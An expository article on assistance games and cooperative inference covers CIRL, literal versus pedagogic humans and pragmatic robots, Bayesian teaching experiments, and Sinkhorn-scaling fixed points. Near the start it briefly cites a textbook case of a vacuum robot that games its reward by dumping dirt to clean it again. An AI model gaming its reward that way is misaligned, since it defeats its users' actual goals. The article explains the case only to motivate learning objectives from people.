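# Teaching by acting: pedagogic humans and pragmatic robots in assistance games

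## The assistance game and the ordinary reading of human behaviour

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards a goal that only the person knows. The two players, by convention a human ("she") and a robot, share an environment and a reward. The robot does not know at first what earns the reward and must learn this mostly from what the human does. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence use the model to study how a machine could serve someone whose wishes nobody has managed to write down. What the robot learns depends largely on whether it assumes she is simply doing the task or choosing her actions knowing that it is learning from them.

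The assistance game was proposed because hand-written objectives go wrong. In a textbook case, the best policy for a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed that the machine instead learn the objective from the human during the work. The model is also commonly known by the paper's title, usually shortened to CIRL. An earlier version by Fern and colleagues (2014) treated the human as part of the robot's environment. CIRL made her a player with plans of her own, and without that change the model could not represent a human who teaches.

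### A kitchen with one secret

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) put a human and a robot in a kitchen with bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). At every step, each player prepares one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. If they make the dish she wanted, both score 1; otherwise both score 0. She cannot tell the robot which dish she wants. Malik and colleagues impose this restriction to imitate the trouble people have in specifying what they want.

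In the notation of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the game is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle,$$

and each part has its counterpart in the kitchen:

- $S$ is the set of world states. Here a state records how much of each ingredient is ready.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ gives the probability of the next state, given the current one and both actions.
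- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, here the two recipes. Only the human sees the true parameter, $\theta$, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, which depends on $\theta$ and goes to both players alike.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters. Both players know it.
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

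A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions. The human's policy $\pi^H$ may use $\theta$ and everything that has happened so far. The robot's policy $\pi^R$ may use past states and actions only, so the robot cannot read the recipe off the score. Together the two policies earn an expected total of

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

In an assistance game, the human and the robot share one objective, $J$, and the only thing that separates them is that one lacks a piece of information. In the economist's problem of an employer and an employee, by contrast, the employee has desires of his own, and the employer must design incentives around them.

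### Reading her as if she were alone

The established way to learn a goal from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for the reward function that would explain the behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Malik and colleagues point out that IRL assumes the robot is a passive observer and the human acts as an expert in isolation, taking no account of the robot's need to learn.

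Both assumptions suit a camera filming a stranger at a stove. They suit a shared kitchen less well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of coffee: a person who makes a cup efficiently in front of a robot has taught it rather little, whereas she might have shown it where the spare beans are and what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. None of that is efficient coffee-making, so a method that takes efficiency for granted has no place for it. (An easier objection is that a robot which copies her reward function will want coffee itself. The shared payoff deals with that, because the robot's aim is always that *she* should do well.)

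To turn behaviour into evidence, the robot needs to know how probable each action would be under each goal. People make mistakes, so most Bayesian versions of IRL, as Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, notes, assume that the human is Boltzmann-rational:

$$\pi^H(a \mid s; \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta)\big)}.$$

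Here $Q(s, a; \theta)$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ now and acts well afterwards. In IRL she calculates it as if she were acting alone. The parameter $\beta$ determines how strongly her choice depends on value. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random. As $\beta$ grows without limit, she takes only the best actions, choosing evenly among any that tie. In between, an action worth one unit more than another is $e^\beta$ times as likely, or about seven times at $\beta = 2$.

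The robot keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible goal, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever she acts:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a \mid s; \theta)\, b(\theta).$$

Suppose the robot gives soup and sandwich a probability of one half each and then watches the human prepare her first ingredient. To keep the sums short, leave out the option of doing nothing, ignore discounting, and give an ingredient the value 1 if she could still finish her dish after it and 0 if it spoils the dish. For soup, all three ingredients are fine, so each has probability 1/3 whatever $\beta$ is. For a sandwich, bread and meat have value 1 and tomatoes have value 0. At $\beta = 2$ a sandwich-maker therefore chooses bread with probability $e^2/(2e^2+1) \approx 0.47$ and tomatoes with probability 0.06. If the human prepares tomatoes, the robot's belief in soup becomes

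$$\frac{0.333 \times 0.5}{0.333 \times 0.5 + 0.063 \times 0.5} \approx 0.84.$$

Other values of $\beta$ give the following.

| $\beta$ | Belief in soup after tomatoes | Belief in soup after bread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Tomatoes are strong evidence because only one recipe uses them. Both recipes use bread, and it counts slightly against soup only because a soup-maker can start with any of three ingredients and a sandwich-maker with either of two. In the last row, the human is equally likely to choose any ingredient her recipe allows, as Malik and colleagues assume in their own comparison with IRL.

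$\beta$ is an assumption the designer makes about the human. If a robot is built with a large $\beta$ and the human absent-mindedly picks a tomato, the robot will treat that one choice as almost conclusive evidence that the human wants soup.

### Best responses and the best pair

A player's *best response* to the other player's fixed policy is the policy that gives the largest $J$ against it. A robot that uses IRL to update its belief as above, and then acts to maximise expected reward under that belief, is best responding to a human who behaves as if alone.

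Finding a best response can still be hard. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate people, held it fixed, and then trained an assistant to respond to it in a building game based on Minecraft. The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty. Human players who built with the assistant needed significantly fewer actions than players who built alone.

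A *team-optimal policy pair* is more demanding, since it maximises $J$ over both policies at once. Each policy in such a pair is a best response to the other, because otherwise the team could gain by changing one of them. But two players can each best-respond to the other and still earn less than they would with a different pair of policies. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) adds that a game may have several optimal pairs, for instance because the players could communicate in more than one way. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimum as what the two could achieve if they could coordinate perfectly before the human learns $\theta$, which someone with a new robot has not had the chance to do.

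A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the full state of its world and chooses actions using a probability distribution over the possible states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any assistance game reduces to a POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, and that the game has an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

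The single agent in the converted problem is an imaginary coordinator, who tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each goal she might have. In the kitchen, the human has four options at each step and there are two recipes, which makes $4^2 = 16$ rules. The robot also has four options, so the coordinator chooses among 64 joint instructions. With six recipes, there are 16,384. The conversion is therefore more useful for understanding optimal play than for computing it. It shows that the human needs to keep track of the robot's past only through what the robot now believes.

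### Why she would choose to inform

With even odds on the two dishes and a human who makes no mistakes and acts as if alone, a robot that names the likelier dish after seeing only the first ingredient is right two times in three. If she wants a sandwich, she prepares bread or meat, the robot's belief in a sandwich rises to 0.6, and it names the right dish. If she wants soup, she starts with tomatoes only a third of the time. Otherwise she starts with bread or meat, and the robot names the wrong dish.

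If she instead starts with tomatoes whenever she wants soup, the robot is right every time, even though it hasn't changed. This takes her no extra work, since soup needs tomatoes anyway.

A robot that knows more about what the human wants earns more reward for her, so she has a reason to act informatively. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, the shared reward already encourages her to teach and the robot to learn, so the rules do not need to require teaching. According to Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the central difficulty is that actions both earn reward and signal what the human wants. The most useful action is not always the clearest one, so teaching can mean giving up some immediate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some games the human does better by departing from expert behaviour.

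The robot has a reason to expect this of her. If it knows that she always starts with tomatoes when she wants soup, then when she starts with bread, it can believe with probability 1, instead of 0.6, that she wants a sandwich. But if she has no such habit, the same inference can leave the robot certain that she wants a sandwich when she is trying to make soup.

The papers differ on who moves first within a turn, which determines how soon a signal can help the robot. In the original definition, the human and the robot choose at the same moment, so what she does now can help the robot only from the next turn on. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets the human see the robot's action before she commits to hers, on the grounds that people can usually predict what a robot is about to do once they have seen it begin. She can then react to a mistake in progress,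 but the robot still has to wait a turn to use what her reaction reveals. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) and in the work of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human acts first, and the robot sees her action and responds within the same turn. Signalling can help in a one-turn game only under this last order, so the meaning of a result about what a robot can learn "in one step" depends on the order of moves.

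In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) sort the players into four types, each of which responds to the one before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the same hierarchy but number its levels differently.

| Player | Behaviour | Milli and Dragan | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human | Pursues the task without regard to what the robot will infer | $H_0$ | H0 |
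| Literal robot | Infers the reward on the assumption that the human is literal | $R_0$ | R1 |
| Pedagogic human | Takes account of what the literal robot will infer | $H_1$ | H2 |
| Pragmatic robot | Infers the reward on the assumption that the human is pedagogic | $R_1$ | R3 |

The two papers thus use the label R1 for opposite kinds of robot. Milli and Dragan also call the last player the "pedagogic robot". Fisac and colleagues chose the word "pragmatic", comparing the robot to a listener who interprets a remark by asking why the speaker would have made it. The ladder could have more than four rungs, but Fisac and colleagues do not use it. They look directly for a pair of policies that already fit each other.

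"Pedagogic" covers two rather different kinds of human. In the simplest model that Milli and Dragan use, the human picks a demonstration according to how strongly it would make the literal robot believe in the true reward, so her only purpose is to inform the robot. The human in Fisac and colleagues' model wants a meal cooked, and she informs the robot only as far as this helps the two of them cook it. She has no reason to keep teaching once nothing more she could convey would change what the robot does.

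## The Bayesian model of teaching by example

Psychologists had already used a rule like the one in Milli and Dragan's simplest model to explain how people teach with examples. Shafto and Goodman proposed this model of teaching in 2008, and *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) developed it and tested it in three experiments.

A teacher has a concept $h$ in mind, and a learner has to work out which one it is. The teacher cannot state the concept. She can only show some data $d$, such as a few objects that fall under it, and she chooses them by what the learner would then believe:

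$$P_T(d \mid h) \propto P_L(h \mid d)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $P_L(h \mid d)$ is the learner's belief in the true concept after seeing $d$. The learner arrives at that belief by Bayes' rule, with the teacher's way of choosing as the likelihood:

$$P_L(h \mid d) = \frac{P_T(d \mid h)\, P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_T(d \mid h')\, P(h')}.$$

$P(h)$ is the learner's belief beforehand. Later work calls this pair of equations *cooperative inference*. The robot in the kitchen updated its belief the same way, but its likelihood described a person who was just cooking.

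The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favours the more convincing data. If she can show one of two data sets, and the first would raise the learner's belief in the true concept to 0.6 and the second to 0.4, then at $\alpha = 1$ she shows the first 60% of the time. At $\alpha = 5$ the odds are $0.6^5$ to $0.4^5$, or about 7.6 to 1, so she shows it about 88% of the time. At $\alpha = 0$ she ignores the learner and picks evenly among all data that are true of the concept. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the probability that she shows the first approaches 1. The exponent $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in the model of a Boltzmann-rational human, with the logarithm of the learner's belief in place of the reward.

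Always showing the best data works well if the teacher knows exactly what the learner considers possible. Shafto and colleagues prefer the softer rule because it works better when the teacher is slightly wrong about this. They set $\alpha$ to 1 in every simulation, so they did not tune it to fit their results.

Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who assumes the data are random, work out how a teacher would choose data for that learner, then how a learner would interpret that teacher's choices, and so on until another round changes nothing. The equations can have several solutions, and the starting point determines which one this procedure reaches.

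### How the same examples support different conclusions

Most models of learning assume that examples turn up by chance, and Shafto and colleagues distinguish two versions of this assumption. In *weak sampling*, someone picks any object at random and says truthfully whether it belongs to the concept. If the concept is "cat", the object could be a desk. In *strong sampling*, someone picks at random among the cats. A learner who assumes strong sampling favours narrow concepts, because a concept with few examples gives each of them a higher probability. In *pedagogical sampling*, a teacher instead chooses by the first equation above, so her choice also depends on what else the learner might take the concept to be.

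A simplified version of a game from their appendix shows how much this matters. Three squares lie in a row. The concept is a strip that covers the left two squares, the right two, or all three, and the learner initially considers these equally likely. The learner sees two examples, the left square and the middle square, both inside the strip. The strip must therefore cover either the left two squares or all three.

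Under weak sampling, someone picked two of the three squares at random and labelled them. The chance of picking this pair was 1/3 whichever strip is true, so the learner's belief in the short strip is 0.5. Under strong sampling, the short strip could have produced only this pair, while the long strip could have produced any of three pairs. The learner's belief in the short strip is therefore $1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75$.

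A teacher with the long strip in mind would do better to show the two end squares, because only the long strip contains both. A learner who assumes strong sampling would then have a belief of 1 in the long strip, compared with 0.25 after seeing either of the other pairs. At $\alpha = 1$ the teacher therefore shows the ends with probability 2/3 and the left and middle squares with probability 1/6. A learner who knows this and sees the left and middle squares has a belief of $1/(1 + 1/6) \approx 0.86$ in the short strip. One more round of the same reasoning raises this to 0.90, and further rounds bring it closer to 1.

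People also act on purpose without teaching anyone. In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank give the example of Bob, who presses both buttons on a box and makes a light come on. The light may need button A, button B, or both. An onlooker who considers only the physical evidence has to treat the three as equally likely. If the onlooker knows that Bob understands the box and wants the light on, his pressing both buttons is some evidence that the light needs both, because otherwise he could have pressed just one. If Bob chooses evenly among the presses that would work, the onlooker's belief that the light needs both is 0.5. If Bob is instead showing the onlooker how the box works, the onlooker can be much more confident that the light needs both, because pressing both when one would do is a poor way to explain the box. A literal robot interprets the human's actions as if she only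 wanted the light on, while a pragmatic robot interprets them as teaching.

### Rectangles, widgets and switches

In the first experiment of Shafto and colleagues, 73 students played the *rectangle game*. A teacher sees a rectangle on a square board and clicks on points to help someone else guess it. Green circles mark points inside the rectangle, and red crosses mark points outside it. The learner needs six well-placed points, two inside and four outside, to be certain of the rectangle, but two points in opposite corners are enough if the learner assumes that they are corners. The model therefore predicts that teachers will put inside points in the corners and outside points close to the edge.

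Eighteen of the students taught, choosing two points for each of 30 rectangles. After adjustment for area, 87% of their inside points fell in the corners and 97% of their outside points fell in the band nearest the edge. These students and another 26 then drew rectangles to fit pairs of points they were told a teacher had chosen. Given two inside points, both groups tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners. The remaining 29 students, who chose their own points and found out only whether each was inside, showed no such tendency. That comparison is imperfect because the last group saw different points and was also told something different about them.

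The second experiment distinguished the teaching model from strong sampling, in which examples are chosen at random. It used an invented object, a "widget", containing a line whose length varied around an average. Twenty-eight students looked through 27 widgets and chose three to teach someone else the range of lengths. Random choice would usually give three of medium length. Nearly half the students chose one short, one medium and one long, as the model predicts, and the model fitted the full set of choices much better than strong sampling did ($\chi^2 = 69$, $p < 0.001$).

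The experimenters then gave three widgets to each of 84 other people and asked how likely other lengths were to be widgets. Some people saw sets that the teachers had chosen, and others saw random sets. In both cases, the experimenters told some people that a teacher had chosen the set and others that it was random. People who thought a teacher had chosen their set accepted a narrower range of lengths ($p < 0.005$). People who saw a teacher's set but thought it was random accepted the broadest range, and people who saw a random set but thought a teacher had chosen it accepted the narrowest. The two groups with correct information fell in between, in the order the model predicts.

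In the third experiment, 86 students taught or learned causal structures, which describe how three variables switch each other on. The teacher could give two demonstrations, each showing the effect of switching on one variable. In a chain, the first variable turns on the second and the second turns on the third, so the most helpful lesson is to switch on the first and then the second. With a common cause, the first variable turns on both of the others, and the model ranks switching on the first variable twice as the best lesson. The correlation between the model's predictions and the students' choices was at least 0.94 for each of the three causal structures.

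Suppose a learner sees someone switch on the first variable twice, and all the variables come on both times. The evidence fits both a chain and a common cause, but a teacher with a chain in mind would have switched on the second variable next. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the demonstrations favoured the common cause, while those who thought someone was only exploring did not. The second group did lean the predicted way in another ambiguous case. When a causal link had failed, only students who had already played the teacher drew the predicted conclusions.

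The best examples also depend on what the learner can perceive. Avrahami and colleagues found in 1997 that people teaching hard-to-distinguish categories choose examples well away from the boundary, whereas teachers in the rectangle game choose outside points close to it. Shafto and colleagues reproduced the preference for distant examples in their model by adding noise to the learner's perception.

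In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the equations on a harder task, fitting $\alpha$ to each person. They asked 151 people to convey three short bead patterns with a single necklace of ten beads in two colours. Writing the colours as 0 and 1, the necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain the patterns 000, 11 and 001. The first also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns and the second fits 46, so the model favours the first. People also made simpler necklaces than random choice would, and the model described their choices better than strong sampling did. In a second experiment, 295 people learned more from the model's necklaces than from random ones, but they learned most from necklaces made by people. The model came closer to human teaching when Ham and colleagues added a preference for placing the patterns in order from the left,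 so human teachers apparently rely on shared reading habits that the two equations leave out.

### What a teacher leaves out

When a teacher chooses her examples, the learner can draw conclusions from the ones she left out. Suppose she demonstrates one function of a new toy and stops. If she had known of others, she would have shown them too, so there are probably no others. The learner couldn't conclude this from watching someone discover the function by accident. The kitchen robot made the same kind of inference when it ruled out soup because the human had not started with tomatoes.

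Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, tested this on 85 children aged four to six in a science museum. Their toy squeaked when someone pulled a tube, and it also had a light, a musical pad and a hidden mirror. For one group, the experimenter said she would show how the toy worked and demonstrated the squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but she interrupted herself right afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. For a third group she made the toy squeak as if by accident, and for a fourth she only looked at it. She then left each child to play.

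| What the child saw | Time playing | Share of time on the squeaker | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson | 119 s | 68% | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| A lesson broken off | 180 s | 53% | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| An accident | 133 s | 38% | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | – | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The children who received a complete lesson differed significantly from the rest on every measure. The interrupted lesson is the most useful comparison because those children heard the same introduction and saw the same squeak, but could not tell whether the experimenter had finished.

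The model also implies that a lesson meant for someone else can support the inference, provided that person starts with similar beliefs. In a second experiment with 64 children, those taught directly found 0.50 other functions on average, and those who overheard a lesson to another child found 0.75. The average was 1.31 for children who overheard a lesson to an adult and 1.00 for those who watched the experimenter squeak the toy for her own pleasure. Bonawitz and colleagues admit that the children may have paid less attention when the pupil was an adult, although they learned the squeak equally well.

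*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* later narrowed the finding. Instruction reduced the range of children's exploration only when it came with a demonstration. This fits the model, because without a demonstration the learner has no choice of example by the teacher to interpret.

The taught children reasoned well but reached a false conclusion. The experimenter knew of all four functions and deliberately showed only one, so the children missed the other three because they trusted her as a teacher.

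### Talking and programming as kinds of teaching

*Rational speech act* models apply similar mathematics to language. In Frank and Goodman's 2012 version, a speaker refers to one of several objects and a listener works out which. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". Taken literally, the word fits two objects equally well, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one. If speakers choose each word in proportion to how strongly it would make a literal listener believe in the intended object, they say "blue" half the time for the blue square and a third of the time for the blue circle. A listener who reasons about this choice therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. Fisac and colleagues compare their pragmatic robot to this kind of listener.

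Shafto and colleagues see two main differences between communicating with words and teaching by example. A speaker usually identifies something specific, whereas a teacher conveys a general concept. Words also get their meanings from convention, while examples are informative because they are instances of the concept. A point inside the rectangle is inside it even if the learner doesn't know that someone is teaching. The calculations differ too. Frank and Goodman's listener reasons only about a speaker who addresses a literal listener, while Shafto and colleagues continue until the teacher's and learner's rules are consistent with each other.

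In *machine teaching*, the teacher knows the learner's algorithm and designs training data that will lead it to the right answer with as few examples as possible. To teach a program the cut-off between two classes on a scale, the teacher can show it one example just below the cut-off and one just above. The program learns from these two examples as it would from any others. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, note that machine teaching research mostly optimises the teacher for learners of this kind, so it corresponds to a pedagogic human paired with a literal robot.

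Ouyang and Frank tried improving the learner instead. They asked 39 people to teach four rules about strings of text, such as "exactly five digits", by giving examples. These teachers often gave a string that followed the rule and then altered it slightly to break it, such as 12345 followed by 1234. One program treated the examples as random, and another treated them as chosen by a helpful teacher. The second did at least about as well at every setting and sometimes far better, raising accuracy from 0.25 to 0.8 in one case. The test was small, with only three candidate rules for each program to choose from. At $\alpha = 1$ the second program had no advantage, and Ouyang and Frank suggest that people may teach with a higher $\alpha$.

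### Do people reason this way?

One objection to the model is that hardly anyone playing the rectangle game thinks about how the learner will interpret the teacher's reasoning. Shafto and colleagues reply that their equations describe the solution to the problem, and people may reach it without going through the steps. They suggest that teaching may leave people with a memory of which examples suit which concepts, which they can later recall instead of reasoning through each step. Students who had taught before they learned showed all three predicted effects in the rectangle game and all four in the causal experiment, while those who only learned showed two in each. *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (2026) likewise separates what teaching achieves from how the teacher does it, and argues that simple rules of thumb can be enough.

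Some people do seem to think about the learner. Vélez, Chen and colleagues, in *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, scanned 28 people while they chose examples and found evidence that they tracked the learner's beliefs. But this takes effort, and according to *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, teachers can use simpler rules instead.

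The reply works as long as the simple rule and the full calculation pick the same examples. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which they can differ. A learner who knows only some of the links in a network takes the best route they can find, collecting points on the way. The teacher watches one trip and reveals one link. She can work out which links the learner seems not to know, or simply reveal the link between the places with the most points. In the human experiments, teachers' scores fell into two clusters, consistent with some people working out what the learner didn't know and others using the simple rule. Practice on networks where the simple rule worked made people worse at teaching on networks where it failed. People taught better when the experimenters had them first mark three links that the learner might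 not know.

Harootonian and colleagues gave the same task to a range of language models and found that the full Bayesian calculation best described most models' choices. Human teachers were more mixed, so a learner who assumes that every human teacher makes this calculation will sometimes mistake a choice for a deliberate hint when the teacher was only following the points.

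## Fixed points of recursive teacher–learner reasoning

A solution to the two equations of cooperative inference is a *fixed point*, meaning that another round of mutual reasoning leaves both players' rules unchanged. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) worked out when the reasoning converges to a fixed point and how well the teacher and the learner then understand each other.

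### Each round rescales a table

Take the kitchen again, without the meat for now, and suppose that the human only wants to tell the robot which dish she has in mind. She does this by picking up one ingredient. Bread goes into both dishes and tomatoes only into soup, so the starting table is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a row for each piece of data (bread, tomatoes) and a column for each hypothesis (sandwich, soup). A 1 means that the ingredient fits the dish.

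If both dishes are equally likely beforehand, the prior cancels out of Bayes' rule. The learner's belief in a dish is then the table's entry divided by the sum of its row. With $\alpha = 1$ and no prior preference among the ingredients, the teacher does the same with columns: her probability of showing an ingredient is the learner's belief divided by the sum of its column. A round of reasoning therefore consists of dividing every row by its sum and then every column by its sum. Mathematicians call this Sinkhorn–Knopp scaling. The first round gives a learner's matrix $L$ and a teacher's matrix $T$:

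$$L^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A learner who interprets the teacher's choices literally cannot tell from bread whether she means a sandwich or soup. The teacher has to use bread for a sandwich, but for soup she favours tomatoes over bread by two to one. In the next round, the learner takes this preference into account and treats bread as evidence for a sandwich.

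Yang and colleagues measure success with the *transmission index*,

$$\mathrm{TI}(L, T) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h} \sum_{d} P_L(h \mid d)\, P_T(d \mid h),$$

where $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses. It is the learner's average belief in the hypothesis the teacher has in mind. After one round it is $\frac12\left(\frac12 \cdot 1 + \frac12 \cdot \frac13 + 1 \cdot \frac23\right) = \frac23$.

| Round | Belief in sandwich after bread | Chance of tomatoes for soup | Transmission index |
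|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 6/7 | 6/7 |
| 50 | 99/100 | 100/101 | 100/101 |
| $k$ | $1 - 1/(2k)$ | $2k/(2k+1)$ | $2k/(2k+1)$ |

The index tends to 1 but never reaches it in a finite number of rounds. It equals 1 only if the learner is certain of the right dish after every ingredient the teacher might show. Dividing one positive number by another never gives zero, so after any number of rounds the teacher still has some chance of showing bread for soup.

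If meat replaces the tomatoes, the only ingredients are bread and meat. Each fits both dishes, so every entry of the table is 1. Scaling turns every entry into 1/2, the index is 1/2, and further rounds change nothing. The players could use bread for a sandwich and meat for soup, or the other way round, and be right every time, but they would need a convention because the table doesn't favour either code.

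### When understanding can become perfect

A *positive diagonal* of a square table is a set of nonzero entries, one from each row, with no two in the same column. The table for bread and tomatoes has exactly one, made up of the top-left and bottom-right entries, because the only other choice includes the zero. The all-ones table has two. Each positive diagonal is a possible code, which assigns each hypothesis a different piece of data that fits it.

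Yang and colleagues take their convergence theorem from Sinkhorn and Knopp (1967). If a square table has at least one positive diagonal, the learner's and teacher's matrices converge to the same limit, in which every row and every column sums to 1. The proof tracks the product of the entries along one positive diagonal. Once the rows sum to 1, the column sums average 1, so their product is at most 1. Dividing the columns by their sums therefore cannot lower the diagonal's product, and the same holds for the rows. Since the diagonal's product can never exceed 1, it converges, and it stops rising only when all the sums equal 1. In the bread and tomatoes example, the product is 1/2, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on.

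The transmission index at this limit is the *cooperative index*. According to the representation theorem of Yang and colleagues, three conditions are equivalent for a square table with at least one positive diagonal:

- The cooperative index is 1.
- The table has exactly one positive diagonal.
- Reordering the rows and columns makes the table triangular, with positive entries on the main diagonal and only zeros below it.

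Scaling keeps every entry that lies on some positive diagonal positive and shrinks all the others towards zero. The limit is therefore a single code if there is only one positive diagonal, but a mixture of codes that leaves the learner unsure if there are several.

Number words illustrate how elimination resolves the ambiguity in a triangular table. Suppose between zero and three apples on a table are red, and each number word literally means "at least" that number. If no apple is red, only "zero" is true. If one is red, "zero" and "one" are both true, but the speaker needs "zero" for the previous case, which leaves "one". The same elimination gives "two" and "three" their exact meanings. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), full mutual reasoning reaches an index of 1 in this example, while an approximation that stops after one step reaches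 0.5. The strips in the simplified rectangle game also form a triangular table, so further rounds brought the learner's belief ever closer to 1.

Perfect understanding depends on the zeros in the table. If both players know that a sandwich-maker might pick up tomatoes by mistake, the 0 becomes 0.01 and the table has two positive diagonals. At the limit, the learner's belief in the right dish after seeing the usual ingredient is 0.91, and the index is only 0.83. A Boltzmann-rational human with a finite $\beta$ has some chance of taking every action, so a table of her action probabilities has no zeros. With $\alpha = 1$, a learner who starts from such a table remains uncertain even after infinitely many rounds of mutual reasoning.

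Yang and colleagues found the same in a regression problem, where data sets had to convey whether a curve was linear or quadratic. They compared three assumptions about measurement error, and only the one that ruled out large errors allowed an index of 1 at every signal strength they tried.

### Spare ingredients and unequal odds

With all three ingredients back, the table has three rows and two columns:

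$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

for bread, meat and tomatoes. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2019), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, proved that scaling converges for a table of any shape, provided that no row or column consists entirely of zeros. If the table isn't square, the learner's and teacher's matrices have different limits, because the rows and columns of one matrix cannot all sum to 1.

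In this kitchen, the learner's belief that the teacher wants soup, after seeing bread or meat, starts at 1/2, falls to 1/3, then 2/7, and levels off at 1/4. A teacher who wants soup shows tomatoes only two thirds of the time, and the index levels off at 3/4. The players understand each other less well than they did with bread and tomatoes alone, and the only change is the addition of meat, a second ingredient that can signal a sandwich.

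This result comes from assuming that the teacher has no prior preference among the ingredients. In the limit, she uses each of them equally often, so bread and meat make up two thirds of her lessons. Only half of her lessons are about sandwiches, so she must sometimes show bread or meat to teach soup. If she is instead inclined from the start to show tomatoes twice as often as bread and twice as often as meat, the index tends to 1.

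*A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* extends the scaling method to unequal priors by requiring the rows and columns of the joint table to add up to the prior probabilities of the data and the hypotheses. The representation theorem does not carry over unchanged, because the players may not understand each other perfectly even when the table is triangular. When soup has a prior probability of 0.7 in the bread and tomatoes example, sandwiches account for only 0.3 of all lessons. Bread is used in half of all lessons, so the remaining 0.2 must be for soup, and the learner's belief in soup after seeing bread settles at 0.4.

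### Choosing in proportion and choosing the best

A fixed point of cooperative inference need not be a pair of best responses. In the kitchen with three ingredients, the index stops at 3/4 because the teacher shows each ingredient with probability proportional to the belief in the intended dish that it would give the learner. A best-responding teacher would always show tomatoes for soup, since they make the learner certain. That change alone would raise the index to 7/8, and it would reach 1 once the learner took the change into account.

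The perfect code is also a fixed point of proportional choice in this kitchen. If the learner rules out soup after bread or meat, the teacher never uses them for soup, and the learner is right to rule it out. But this fixed point is unstable. If the learner gives soup a small probability after bread, each round roughly doubles that probability until it nears 1/4. The instability disappears if the teacher favours the more convincing ingredients more strongly. At $\alpha = 2$, the learner's probability of soup after bread falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/10 and 0.02, and continues towards zero.

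Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, explain what proportional choice optimises. They studied the rational speech act model, which uses the same recursion for speakers and listeners, and proved that every step raises or leaves unchanged the quantity

$$G_\alpha = \mathcal{H}(D \mid H) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_L(h \mid d) - C(d)\big].$$

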